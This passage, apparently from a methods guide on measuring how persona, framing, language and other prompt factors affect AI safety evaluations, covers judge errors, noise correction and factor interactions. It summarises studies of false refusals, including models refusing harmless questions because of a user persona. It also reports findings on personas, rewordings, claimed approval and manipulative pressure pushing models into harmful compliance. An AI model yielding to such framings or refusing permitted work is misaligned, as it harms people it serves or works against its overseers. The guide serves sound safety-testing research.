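| 1 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

With at least two replicates per cell, the experimenter can estimate the noise and subtract it:

1. For a cell where a share p of the r responses was harmful, estimate the noise in its rate as p(1 − p) / (r − 1). Average this over all the cells.
2. Subtract 7/8 of the average from the variance of the eight rates. The fraction is 7/8 because eight noisy numbers vary a little less around their own mean than around the true one.
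3. For the same reason, subtract 1/2 of the average from the numerator of each total index, which comes from pairs of cells.

Averaged over many experiments with five replicates, the noise is 0.0151, the variance of the rates falls from 0.0432 to 0.03, and the numerator for language falls from 0.0076 to zero. In a single experiment, the corrected index of an irrelevant factor will often be slightly negative, which means there is no sign of an effect.

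*Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators* (2022) describes splitting a budget between replicates and new prompts as a trade-off between bias and variance. It cites a method by Gildas Mazo that chooses the split to limit errors in ranking the factors, which suits an experimenter who mainly wants a ranking.

### How much responses vary

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* measured the noise by sampling 100 responses from each of 12 models to each of ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle. For the originality of ideas, prompts explained 36% of the variance, the choice of model 41%, their interaction 12% and repeated sampling 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained only 4%, the choice of model 51% and repeated sampling 34%.

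Both sets of figures come from the same responses, so a prompt factor can be important for one outcome and trivial for another. If the study had collected only one response per pair, it could not have separated the interaction from the noise. The tasks were creative, so the percentages probably don't apply to refusals.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four fairly small open-weight models. The runs used four settings of *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Each response was judged to be a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more than one of these verdicts. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three responses and 97.8% with ten.

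Larsen recommends one to ten responses per prompt, depending on the temperature, to find the majority verdict. A sensitivity analysis needs rates, because the majority verdict is the same for a model that refuses a prompt 60% of the time and one that refuses it 95% of the time.

The instability also varied widely by type of request. For 89% of the copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, while no self-harm request was that unstable. An experimenter should therefore estimate the noise from every cell and request, as in the steps above, rather than measure it on a few prompts and assume it is the same everywhere.

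Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, found a similar pattern when rewording requests that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had refused. The models still refused about 95% of the reworded versions, but for 28% to 32% of the original requests, at least one of the 25 rewordings got partial or full compliance. These failures were concentrated in certain requests. If they had been spread evenly, about 70% of the requests would have had at least one. The type of content requested mattered more than the style of rewording. Each rewording ran only once, so some of the failures may be due to chance rather than the wording.

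### When the judge creates the effect

More replicates don't help if the judge is wrong. Suppose the true harmful rate is 1% in each of two languages, and the judge catches 90% of harmful completions in both. It wrongly flags 1% of the harmless responses in the first language and 5% in the second. The measured rates are:

first language: 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.9%

second language: 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.9%

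The experimenter would report that the second language triples the rate of harmful outputs, although language has no effect. A larger sample would only make the false result more statistically significant.

Judge errors matter much less if their rates are the same in every cell. The measured rate is then a linear function of the true rate, so all the differences between cells shrink by the same proportion. The indices don't change, because they are shares of the variance of the rates. Judge errors therefore affect a ranking mainly if the judge's accuracy varies with the factors, and there is good evidence that it does.

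Language is the best-documented case. In the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government institutes tested two models in ten languages and had people check a judge model's verdicts. The judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The disagreements most commonly came from responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation, found that judges agreed with people more than 85% of the time in most languages but notably less often in Igbo.

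High agreement can be misleading when nearly all responses get the same verdict. Two judges that each flag 2% of responses at random will agree 96% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Six judges rated the same responses in six languages. On advice in areas such as finance, one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. The judges agreed much more on requests involving violence and other overt harms.

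*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the tone of a response flips a small share of some judges' verdicts, and that which model looks safest depends on the judge and on the sample of responses. This is a particular concern for personas and framings, which tend to change the tone of the response.

Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the response. Jordan compared a rule that looks for refusal phrases at the start of a response with a judge that read the responses. The rule put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, against 20.9% for the judge, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which words its refusals more conversationally, the rule found 7.0% and the judge 11.5%. The gap between the models was therefore 26 percentage points under the rule, compared with 9 under the judge.

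*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four judges against 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy was often close to chance and varied with the tested model and the type of harm. Another judge had already flagged all the labeled responses as harmful, so they were harder to judge than average, but they are also the kind of responses that determine a harmful rate.

### Correcting the rates with human labels

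If people label a sample of the responses, the experimenter can estimate two properties of the judge. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful completions it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless responses it doesn't flag. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

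true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0189 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 1% for the first language and (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 1% for the second, so the false effect disappears.

The correction has to be made separately for each level. If the experimenter pooled the labels from both languages, the specificity would be 97%, and the corrected rates would be −1.3%, which is impossible, and 3.3%. The gap between the languages would grow from 4.0 to 4.6 percentage points.

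Fiedler (2026) reports a real case of this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, which compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put it 33 points behind. Correcting each model separately gave a confidence interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate. The judge was so poor at grading Gemma 3's answers that the correction formula's denominator was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error.

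Another method, called PPI++, held up better:

estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the labelled ones)

The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With a poor judge, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In the biology case, the estimate had the right direction but put the difference at 14.9 points. When a judge is this bad, the experimenter should replace it or state a weaker conclusion.

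Harmful completions are often so rare that correcting for judge errors requires many human labels. If people label 200 responses in the second language as harmless and the judge has flagged ten of them, the estimated false-positive rate is 5%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. This standard error is larger than the harmful rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to divide the labels between harmful and harmless responses that narrows the interval.

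A cheaper approach is to have people check every flagged response. With 1,400 responses in each language, the judge would flag about 26 in the first and 82 in the second, and people would confirm about 13 in each. This removes the false effect as long as the judge misses the same share of harmful completions in both languages. The joint testing exercise suggests that it may not, so people should also check a random sample of the unflagged responses and extra ones that begin with a warning.

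The labels should cover every language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes this in its checklist. For *IndicSafe*, bilingual reviewers checked 5% of the responses, spread across languages and types of harm, and their chance-corrected agreement with the judge was about 0.64. People also make mistakes, and Vij and colleagues report that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, so it is worth having two people label each response.

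### When harmful completions are rare

Suppose an experimenter runs 7,000 random prompts and 0.1% of responses are harmful, or about seven in total. Suppose also that Swahili is the most dangerous of five languages, with a rate of 0.2% against 0.075% for each of the others. Swahili would have 2.8 harmful responses on average and each of the others about one. The chance that Swahili alone has the highest count is only about 51%.

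Judge errors make this worse. A judge with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 70 harmless responses alongside the seven harmful ones, so any ranking of prompt factors would mostly reflect the judge's mistakes.

Engineers have the same problem with structures that almost never fail. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) shows how to compute Sobol indices for a rare failure from a set of failures alone. The idea is to compare how often each level occurs among the failures with how often it occurs in the whole population. If Swahili makes up 20% of all prompts but 40% of those that led to harm, its harmful rate must be twice the average. For each factor, the experimenter can compute

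score = average of (share among failures / share among all prompts − 1)²

where the average gives each level its weight in the population. In this example, the ratio is 2 for Swahili and 0.75 for each of the other four languages, so language scores (1 + 4 × 0.0625) / 5 = 0.25. The first-order index for single outcomes is this score times P / (1 − P), where P is the overall harmful rate. With P at 0.001 the index is tiny, but P is the same for every factor, so the scores give the same ranking.

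Chance inflates these scores too. A factor with m equally common levels and no effect scores (m − 1) / n on average, where n is the number of failures. With seven failures, an irrelevant factor with five levels would score 0.57 on average, more than double the true score for language. With 200 failures, it would score 0.02. The method works well for single factors and small combinations. Total indices are feasible only when there are few factors, because a few hundred failures can't cover every combination of many factors.

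At a rate of 0.1%, finding 200 failures at random takes about 200,000 responses. If the outcome is a graded score, *subset simulation* can find them with far fewer:

1. Run 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the highest harm scores.
2. Make random changes to the factors in those 100 prompts. Keep a change only if the new score is at least as high as the lowest of the 100, and continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
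3. Keep the top 100 of these, and repeat.

Each round of subset simulation keeps the top-scoring tenth of prompts, so three rounds reach scores that only one random prompt in 1,000 would get. This takes about 3,000 responses and leaves 100 such prompts, whereas random sampling would need about 100,000 responses to find as many. Derennes, Morio and Simatos (2019) use subset simulation in *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures* to estimate two sensitivity measures together, since knowing only whether a failure occurs may not be enough. A safety tester might likewise want to know which factors make harmful completions more likely and which make them more detailed.

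Subset simulation is difficult to apply to language models. A prompt can survive a round because of one unusual response, so the experimenter should rerun the survivors. The method also needs intermediate scores. If a model either refuses outright or complies fully, the first round doesn't show which prompts are closer to producing an unsafe output. With an open-weight model, the log-odds of refusal can serve as the score, but a factor that makes refusal less certain may not lead to harm.

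Sometimes it isn't possible to rank the prompt factors, but the experimenter can still report an upper limit on the rate of harmful responses. For example, if none of 1,400 Swahili responses is harmful, the true rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence.

### Checking the ranking

**Bootstrap by base request.** A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. From 100 base requests, the experimenter draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the responses to each one drawn. The experimenter then recomputes every index, including the noise subtraction. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each index form its confidence interval. If language ranks above persona in 98% of repetitions, that order is fairly reliable, but if it does so in only 60%, the report should call the two factors tied.

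Resampling single responses instead of requests would make the interval far too narrow in the earlier example, where a persona made a model refuse one base request out of ten. When the experimenter resamples requests, that request is missing from 35% of the samples, and in those samples the persona has no effect. Resampling responses would almost never leave the request out. If the analysis corrects for judge errors, the human labels are a sample too, and Fiedler resamples them separately.

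A bootstrap reuses stored responses, so it doesn't show what a fresh run would change. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated whole runs with the randomness turned off, and between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts still changed, although the changes mostly cancelled out. Narrow intervals also don't prove that a ranking is correct. Eswar and colleagues found that their ranking of neuron rows was highly stable but misleading.

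**A second judge** can score the same responses, which costs about $8 for 7,000 responses at the prices given earlier. The experimenter should compare the two rankings of factors, and not only how often the judges agree. This check matters most for harmful completions. When Al Hasan and Biswas changed judges, the models' false refusal rates under the two judges correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong, so the responses that people label should include some on which both judges agree.

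To test whether an effect depends on wording, the experimenter writes new sentences for every level, ideally without looking at the old ones, and runs them with base requests that the first experiment didn't use. If "nurse" loses its effect, the effect came from the wording of the original sentence. A few hundred prompts are enough to check the largest effects, but not to confirm how the small ones rank.

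Developers often update commercial models without notice, so the experimenter should record the exact version and the date. Rerunning a small part of the design on the next version, with the same prompts and judge, shows whether the ranking of prompt factors still holds. A new version may also write in a different style, which can change the judge's error rates, so the experimenter should have people label a new sample of responses before concluding that the model's behaviour has changed.

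## When factors act together

Two factors interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Whether they interact can depend on whether effects are measured in percentage points or log-odds.

Suppose a model gives harmful completions to 2% of neutral prompts, and that a persona and a framing each multiply the odds of harm by 5.

| Prompt | Harmful rate | Odds | Log-odds |
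|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.0% | 0.020 | −3.89 |
| Persona only | 9.3% | 0.102 | −2.28 |
| Framing only | 9.3% | 0.102 | −2.28 |
| Both | 33.8% | 0.510 | −0.67 |

Each factor alone raises the rate of unsafe outputs by 7.3 percentage points, so without an interaction the rate with both would be 16.5%. The rate with both is 33.8%, so the interaction is 17 points. In log-odds, each factor alone adds 1.61 and the two together add 3.22, so there is no interaction. If all four prompts are equally common, the interaction accounts for 13% of the variance of the rates and none of the variance of the log-odds.

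Other interactions appear on both scales. In the earlier two-by-two example, the nurse persona had no effect on plain prompts but raised the harmful rate from 2% to 42% in a novel, and no change of scale can make those two effects equal.

### Which scale to use

The direction of an interaction can depend on whether effects are measured in percentage points or in odds. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models workplace tools and asked them to do harmful things, such as hiding female job applicants. Some prompts added a sentence claiming that the request already had approval. When the system prompt told the model to refuse unethical requests, this sentence raised the rate of harmful actions from 2.35% to 3.79%. With a neutral system prompt, it raised the rate from 12.27% to 15.10%. The claim of approval therefore had twice the effect under the neutral prompt in percentage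 points (2.8 against 1.4), but a smaller effect in odds, multiplying them by 1.27 instead of 1.64.

Epidemiologists face the same choice when two exposures cause a disease. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* favours differences in rates for deciding where to intervene. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* explains that these differences show how many extra cases the combination produces. A developer deciding where to filter out a risky framing should therefore measure its effect in percentage points. In the first example, removing the framing prevents 24.5 harmful completions per 100 prompts with the persona, but only 7.3 per 100 without it.

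Log-odds are better than percentage points for predicting untested combinations of factors and for comparing models with very different rates of harmful output. A factor that adds 30 points to a rate of 20% can't add 30 points to a rate of 90%, but it can add the same amount to the log-odds of both.

A lack of interaction in log-odds does not show that two factors work separately inside the model. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that neither the additive nor the multiplicative scale points to a particular mechanism. *Annual Research Review*, which covers developmental disorders, does favor a multiplicative scale for studying mechanisms in which one factor creates a vulnerability and another acts on it later.

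Averaging over safe and unsafe models also distorts the odds ratio, bringing it closer to 1 even if it is the same in every model. In Bonás and colleagues' pooled results, replacing the ethical system prompt with the neutral one multiplied the odds of harmful action by 5.6, while a regression that compared each model with itself gave 11.5. The reversal described above also comes from pooled rates, so it may not hold within single models.

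### Detecting an interaction

The basic estimate is a difference between two differences:

interaction = (rate with both − rate with persona only) − (rate with framing only − rate with neither)

Chance errors in all four rates affect the estimate of the interaction. With 500 independent responses for each prompt in the first example, its standard error is 2.9 points, so an interaction of 17 points would be clear, but one of 3 points could be due to chance. The average effect of the framing is half the sum of the same two differences, so its standard error is half as large. Estimating an interaction as precisely as an average effect therefore takes four times as many responses.

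A large gap between a factor's first-order and total indices also indicates an interaction, but doesn't identify the other factor. A regression identifies it, because it has a separate term for the product of each pair of factors. That term's coefficient equals the difference between differences if the experimenter codes the levels as 0 and 1, and a quarter of that if they are coded as −1 and +1.

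Testing many pairs produces false positives. Bonás and colleagues tested 40 interactions between language and social pressure, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. Five had p-values below 0.05, compared with about two expected by chance. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Some analysts test an interaction only if both factors have significant separate effects, as Lauziere and colleagues did in one of their analyses. This reduces the number of tests but would miss factors that cancel each other out, as the nurse and the novel did in an earlier example.

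### How much of the variation comes from interactions

Lauziere and colleagues' study of the sum "3+2=" is unusually informative about interactions because it tested every combination of instruction and examples. Each of the 8,192 prompts combined one of seven instructions, or none, with a subset of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. The outcome was the probability that the model's next token was "5", relative to that probability when the prompt contained only the sum.

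A regression with only separate effects had an adjusted R² of 0.72 for Mistral-7B and 0.76 for GPT-OSS-20B. Adjusted R² is the share of the variance that a regression explains, reduced slightly for each extra term. Adding interactions among up to four examples, with a penalty that shrinks unhelpful coefficients to zero, raised it to 0.85 and 0.80, respectively.

The outcome was a probability rather than a sampled answer, so chance contributed almost nothing to the variance. Interactions must therefore account for nearly all of the 28% and 24% of the variance that the separate effects left unexplained. The larger regression omitted interactions between instructions and examples, which may account for much of the variance it did not explain.

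Many of the interactions were between wrong examples, and they usually made the combined harm smaller. Of the pairs of wrong examples that one analysis selected, 11 of 14 in Mistral-7B and 7 of 9 in GPT-OSS-20B did less harm together than the sum of their separate effects. This may be partly because the effects were measured as changes in a probability, which can't fall below zero. All of these results come from a single arithmetic problem, so the shares could be very different for refusals or harmful completions.

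*Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) found that separate effects explained a similar share in a wider range of models. The median was about 75%, but individual combinations of model, prompt content and question ranged from roughly 30% to 99%.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, found larger interactions. They varied the prompt template, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the output and the model on four alignment tests, including XSTest. Interactions accounted for 41% to 54% of the variance in scores. This share includes differences in how the three small models reacted to the same settings, which a study of one model would not have. With only one score for each combination of settings and model, the analysis also couldn't fully separate interactions from chance.

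The interactions still mattered in practice. Li and colleagues could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models on XSTest by changing the settings and the scoring method.

Bonás and colleagues measured harmful actions in 194,400 trials, so their results are closer to harmful completions. All 40 interactions between language and pressure were smaller than 2 percentage points, but the pressures themselves had small effects, so the interactions can still be large relative to them. Under the neutral prompt, the estimates imply that the claim of prior approval raised harmful actions by about 1.7 points in English and 3.5 in Portuguese and Spanish. If that difference is real, the claim's effect is about twice as large in Portuguese and Spanish as in English.

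A difference between languages may also come from the wording, because a language model adapted the pressure sentences to each culture instead of translating them literally. The estimates are averages over 30 models, so a large interaction in a few models could disappear in the average. The models varied widely, from three that never took a harmful action to Qwen3-14B, which took one in 46% of trials.

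### Combining constraints on code

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, combined three output formats (free-form, JSON and XML), three persona settings (none, developer and senior expert) and three degrees of urgency (none, moderate and extreme). They ran all 27 combinations once on each of 164 programming problems with five OpenAI models.

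For each prompt with all three constraints, the study predicted the success rate by adding the effect of each constraint alone to the baseline rate. It calls the difference between the actual rate and this prediction a three-way interaction, but that difference also includes the interactions between pairs of constraints.

The largest interaction was −12.2 points, for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. The model solved 73.8% of the problems without constraints. Based on the published figures, JSON alone added 5.5 points, moderate urgency added 8.5 and the persona subtracted 2.4. Together, these separate effects would give a rate of 85.4%, but the actual rate was 73.2%.

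The model did almost as well with all three constraints as with none, though Jadhav and colleagues describe this as degradation. The JSON and urgency constraints each helped on their own, but the benefit disappeared when the prompt combined them with the persona. An interaction can therefore be large even when the combination barely changes the outcome.

| Model | Average interaction over eight combinations |
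|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.6 points |
| GPT-4o | −4.2 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.3 points |

The analysis of combined factors excluded the fifth model, o3-mini, because single constraints raised its success rate by 20 to 30 points, leaving little room for further gains. GPT-4o has the same problem. Its predicted success rate for XML with moderate urgency and a persona was 94.5%. Adding log-odds instead would predict about 92%, which removes roughly a third of the gap between prediction and result. For GPT-4o-mini's largest interaction, switching to log-odds changes the prediction by less than a point.

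The eight interactions for each model also aren't independent evidence, because every prediction uses the same baseline. Each prediction equals the sum of three single-constraint rates minus twice the baseline. If the baseline is 3 points too low by chance, all eight interactions will be 6 points too negative. The study's significance tests compare pairs of prompts and don't test the interactions.

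### Combining manipulative styles

An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, tested whether pressure from the user makes models less truthful. The system prompt put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message could contain any combination of four manipulative styles: giving orders, insulting the model, making approval conditional on the answer, and "reality denial", which tells the model to accept the user's version of the facts. With the two system prompts, this makes 32 combinations, which they ran on six models with about 30,000 multiple-choice questions.

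They recorded whether the model answered correctly and, in a version where the user suggested a wrong answer, whether it gave in. An interaction here means that a style changes the log-odds of an outcome by different amounts under the two system prompts. Because the study coded levels as −1 and +1, its coefficients need doubling to give the effect of adding a style. The table shows the results of this conversion for reality denial:

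| Model and outcome | Odds multiplied by, accuracy first | Odds multiplied by, satisfaction first | Significant interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, gives in | 184 | 64 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives in | 3.6 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B, gives in | 2.6 | 4.5 | No |
| Qwen3-14B, answers correctly | 0.73 | 0.20 | Yes |

Reality denial made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to give in under one system prompt and apparently less likely under the other. Its average effect was small and not significant, so an analysis without interactions would have made it look unimportant. An and colleagues suggest that some system prompts weaken the effect of manipulation in this model.

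For Qwen3-14B, the size of the interaction depends on the outcome. None of the open Qwen3 models' interactions was significant for giving in, so the study's description of these models as nearly additive is fair for that outcome. But reality denial reduced Qwen3-14B's odds of a correct answer by 27% under the accuracy prompt and by 80% under the satisfaction prompt.

The regression included only interactions between the system prompt and each style. The same responses could also show whether styles interact with one another, such as whether insults matter more when the user is also giving orders. Since the study reports log-odds, readers need the underlying rates to know how many extra wrong answers each effect produces.

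### Do interactions matter for safety?

If interactions are usually minor, designs with few runs are enough. A fractional design would rank the factors correctly even though it confounds some of their interactions, and a regression on separate effects would predict untested combinations. The arithmetic study and Boix-Adsera and Tessler support this view, since separate effects typically explained about three quarters of the variance. The small interactions in Bonás and colleagues' tests of harmful actions also support it.

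Safety testers are often looking for the worst combinations, and a high R² doesn't mean a regression will find them. Suppose the factors' separate effects produce harmful-output rates across 600 combinations with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and one combination has a rate 40 points higher than those effects predict. Those extra 40 points make up less than 3% of the variance, so a regression on separate effects would have an R² of about 0.97 and still miss the most serious failure.

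Two studies closer to safety report interactions between prompt factors. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models as agents on 300 pairs of situations that differed in one fact, such as whether a policy allowed an upload. They measured how much less often a model took the action when the fact made it unsafe. Presenting the decision as a checkpoint rather than as the next step of the task increased this difference by 8 to 29 points in every model. The interaction between this presentation and the choice of available actions varied in size and direction between models. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the interaction between two parts of a prompt was +35 points in harmful compliance without a persona and −9 points with one, although uncertain labels could account for either figure.

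Some refusal studies varied several factors together but didn't test for interactions. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' regression includes a separate effect for each factor but no interactions. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) varied persona, social group and prompt template, then fitted a separate regression for each. Reanalysing such data would be a low-effort way to learn more about false refusals.

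For harmful completions, an experiment could settle the question like this:

1. Run every cell of a grid on several models, with enough base requests that no single request determines the result.
2. Fit a regression on separate effects, in log-odds, to half of the requests. Use it to predict each cell's harmful rate for the other half.
3. Take the 30 cells with the highest observed rates in the second half and run each another 200 times with new requests.
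4. Compare the new rates with the predictions.

The third step is necessary because the highest rates in a large grid are partly luck. If all 600 cells had a true rate of 12% and each got 12 responses, about six cells would show five or more harmful responses. With 200 new responses from a cell, the standard error at that rate is 2.3 points, so a cell that is truly 40 points worse than predicted would be obvious.

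If the regression predicts nearly all the cells that remain dangerous on the second run, testers can rely on designs that test few combinations to find them. If several of those cells have rates far above their predictions, testers need to run the combinations themselves. Until there is such evidence, it seems reasonable to use a design that tests few combinations to rank factors, but not to declare untested combinations safe. Testers who wrongly assume that interactions don't matter can miss a dangerous combination, while the opposite mistake wastes some queries.

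## What experiments have found about persona, framing, language and context length

The false-refusal study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues is the closest published work to a global sensitivity analysis of prompt factors. It covers 16 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness, and rating offensiveness. Each model answered about 127,000 prompts, with personas and wordings drawn at random from the 15 personas and nine wordings described earlier.

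On average, the models refused 14.68% of the offensiveness prompts, 5.64% of the politeness prompts and 1.37% of the logic prompts. Refusal rates varied much more between models than between these kinds of prompt. Llama2-13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts, and Qwen2.5-32B refused none.

As noted earlier, the study's optimal-transport index puts the model first, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. The published refusal rates are detailed enough to estimate the first three indices and to compare them with first-order Sobol indices. With equal weight for each task, the results are roughly:

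| Factor | Transport index | First-order Sobol index |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Task | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Persona | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The order is the same on the Sobol index, but the persona looks far less important there, explaining only about 1% of the variance in refusals.

The study also fitted a logistic regression, in which the odds of refusal were 64 times as high for offensiveness as for logic, and about 15 times as high for "a Black person" as for "an able-bodied person". Persona can have this large an effect on the odds and still explain little of the variance, because most of the models rarely refused for any persona.

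### What the averages hide

Two models from 2023, Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, account for 72% of all refusals when each task is weighted equally. Without them, the average refusal rate on offensiveness falls from 14.7% to 5.1%. The average effect of each persona therefore mostly reflects those two models, and other models reacted differently. The Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 models refused especially often for "a Black person", while Qwen1.5-32B refused most often for "a non-binary person".

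Wording ranks last, but one part of it, the answer format, had very large effects in some models. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues give the free-format refusal rates on offensiveness for five models. The label-only rates below follow from each model's overall average, assuming that the three formats (one free, two label-only) were equally common:

| Model | Free answer | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61% | 84% |
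| Llama2-13B | 74% | 94% |
| Llama3-8B | 55% | 8% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 52% | 0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 40% | 0% |

The study concludes that models refuse more when they can answer freely. Three of the 16 models did, by 40 points or more, but the two Llama 2 models refused at least 20 points less. These opposite effects partly cancel out in the average, and most of the other 11 models hardly refused anything, so the answer format changes the average by at most about 9 points. A total index for wording, or a separate ranking for each model, would have revealed the effects that this average hides.

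Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suggest that earlier work overestimated the effects of personas. That may be right for the average model, but Qwen1.5-32B refused 17% of the offensiveness prompts that had a persona and none of those without one.

The results also provide no evidence about harmful completions, because all the requests were harmless. All the prompts were in English, and each got a single response with the randomness turned off. A rule identified refusals from their opening words, and nobody checked its classifications by hand.

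### Persona

Personas can have much larger effects on refusals of harmful requests. *PersonaHate* (2026), a project that generates hate speech for research, asked three models for hateful content about 34 identity groups, either directly or with one of 100 personas. Each rate in this table comes from 3,400 prompts:

| Model | Refusals without a persona | Refusals with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 29.5% |
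| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 87.7% |

This test, too, identified refusals using a list of common refusal phrases. The list could miss refusals worded in the voice of the character the model is playing, so the real drop in refusals may be smaller. The test also didn't measure how hateful the remaining responses were.

*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* measured both outcomes. It prompted four commercial Chinese models to comment on 240 social groups, with and without a persona in the system prompt, and collected about 1.5 million responses. An automatic classifier scored each non-refusal for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

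Personas generally raised toxicity in all four models, but their effect on refusals varied. Most personas reduced refusals in Qwen and Ernie, several increased them in DeepSeek, and the effects in Hunyuan were weaker. DeepSeek also had the largest increase in toxicity, nearly 0.40 for one category of persona, so an increase in refusals alone doesn't show that a persona makes the model safer. Short descriptions of character, most of them negative, added about 0.21 to toxicity in Ernie, 0.15 in Qwen and 0.08 in Hunyuan.

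The study also reports that some personas increased toxicity more than 40-fold. Scores can't exceed 1, so the starting scores must have been below 0.025, and the ratio makes the increase sound more dramatic than it is.

The study also found that refusals are unstable. When the researchers sent the same prompts ten times, the refusal rate fell from about 20% to 8% in Ernie and from about 50% to just over 30% in Hunyuan. The drop more likely comes from the scoring than from safeguards weakening with repetition, which is the researchers' explanation. The models had no memory of earlier requests, so the tenth attempt should have had the same refusal rate as the first. In its main analysis, the study counted a prompt as refused only if the model refused it every time, and under such a rule the rate can only fall as attempts accumulate.

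In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) described the user rather than the model, in a sentence placed before a harmless factual question. When the description was unrelated to the question, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on a general-knowledge quiz fell from 88% to 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed (92.8% and 92.3%), so the problem may be much smaller in newer models.

False refusals caused some of the lost accuracy. The researchers examined 2,000 cases in which the unrelated persona changed whether a model answered correctly. In 868 cases, the model claimed not to know something that it had answered without the persona. In 206 it declined because the question seemed irrelevant to the user, and in 65 it refused on ethical grounds. For example, one model refused to tell a safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli. These counts are not refusal rates,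 because the categories overlap and the sample contains only cases where the persona changed the result. But they suggest that safety concerns caused only a small part of the persona effect.

Information about the user can also make AI agents more cautious. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) added a short biography of the user to the prompt that sometimes mentioned a mental health condition. With these additions, models tended to refuse harmful tasks more often, but several also refused harmless tasks more often. When the prompt included a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safeguards), the extra caution was unreliable and disappeared in some models.

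It is also possible that the wording of a persona matters more than the persona itself. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested this on automated decisions about complaints, where the outcome was the probability of a monetary remedy. It crossed 1,000 complaints with 36 personas, two sets of rewrites by different language models, and six orders of the answer options. The variance within complaints divided up as follows:

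| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Persona effects common to both sets of rewrites | 1.6% |
| Differences between the two sets | 47.1% |
| Complaint, persona and set in combination | 38.9% |
| Order of the answer options | 12.5% |

The third row combines the effects of individual rewrites' wording with persona effects that appeared in only one set. The study can't separate the two because each set had only one rewrite of a complaint per persona.

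This result may differ from that of the false-refusal study, where persona ranked above wording, because wording varied far more here. A language model rewrote the whole complaint, whereas Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues put every persona into the same nine sentences. The outcome here also wasn't refusal or harm.

### Framing

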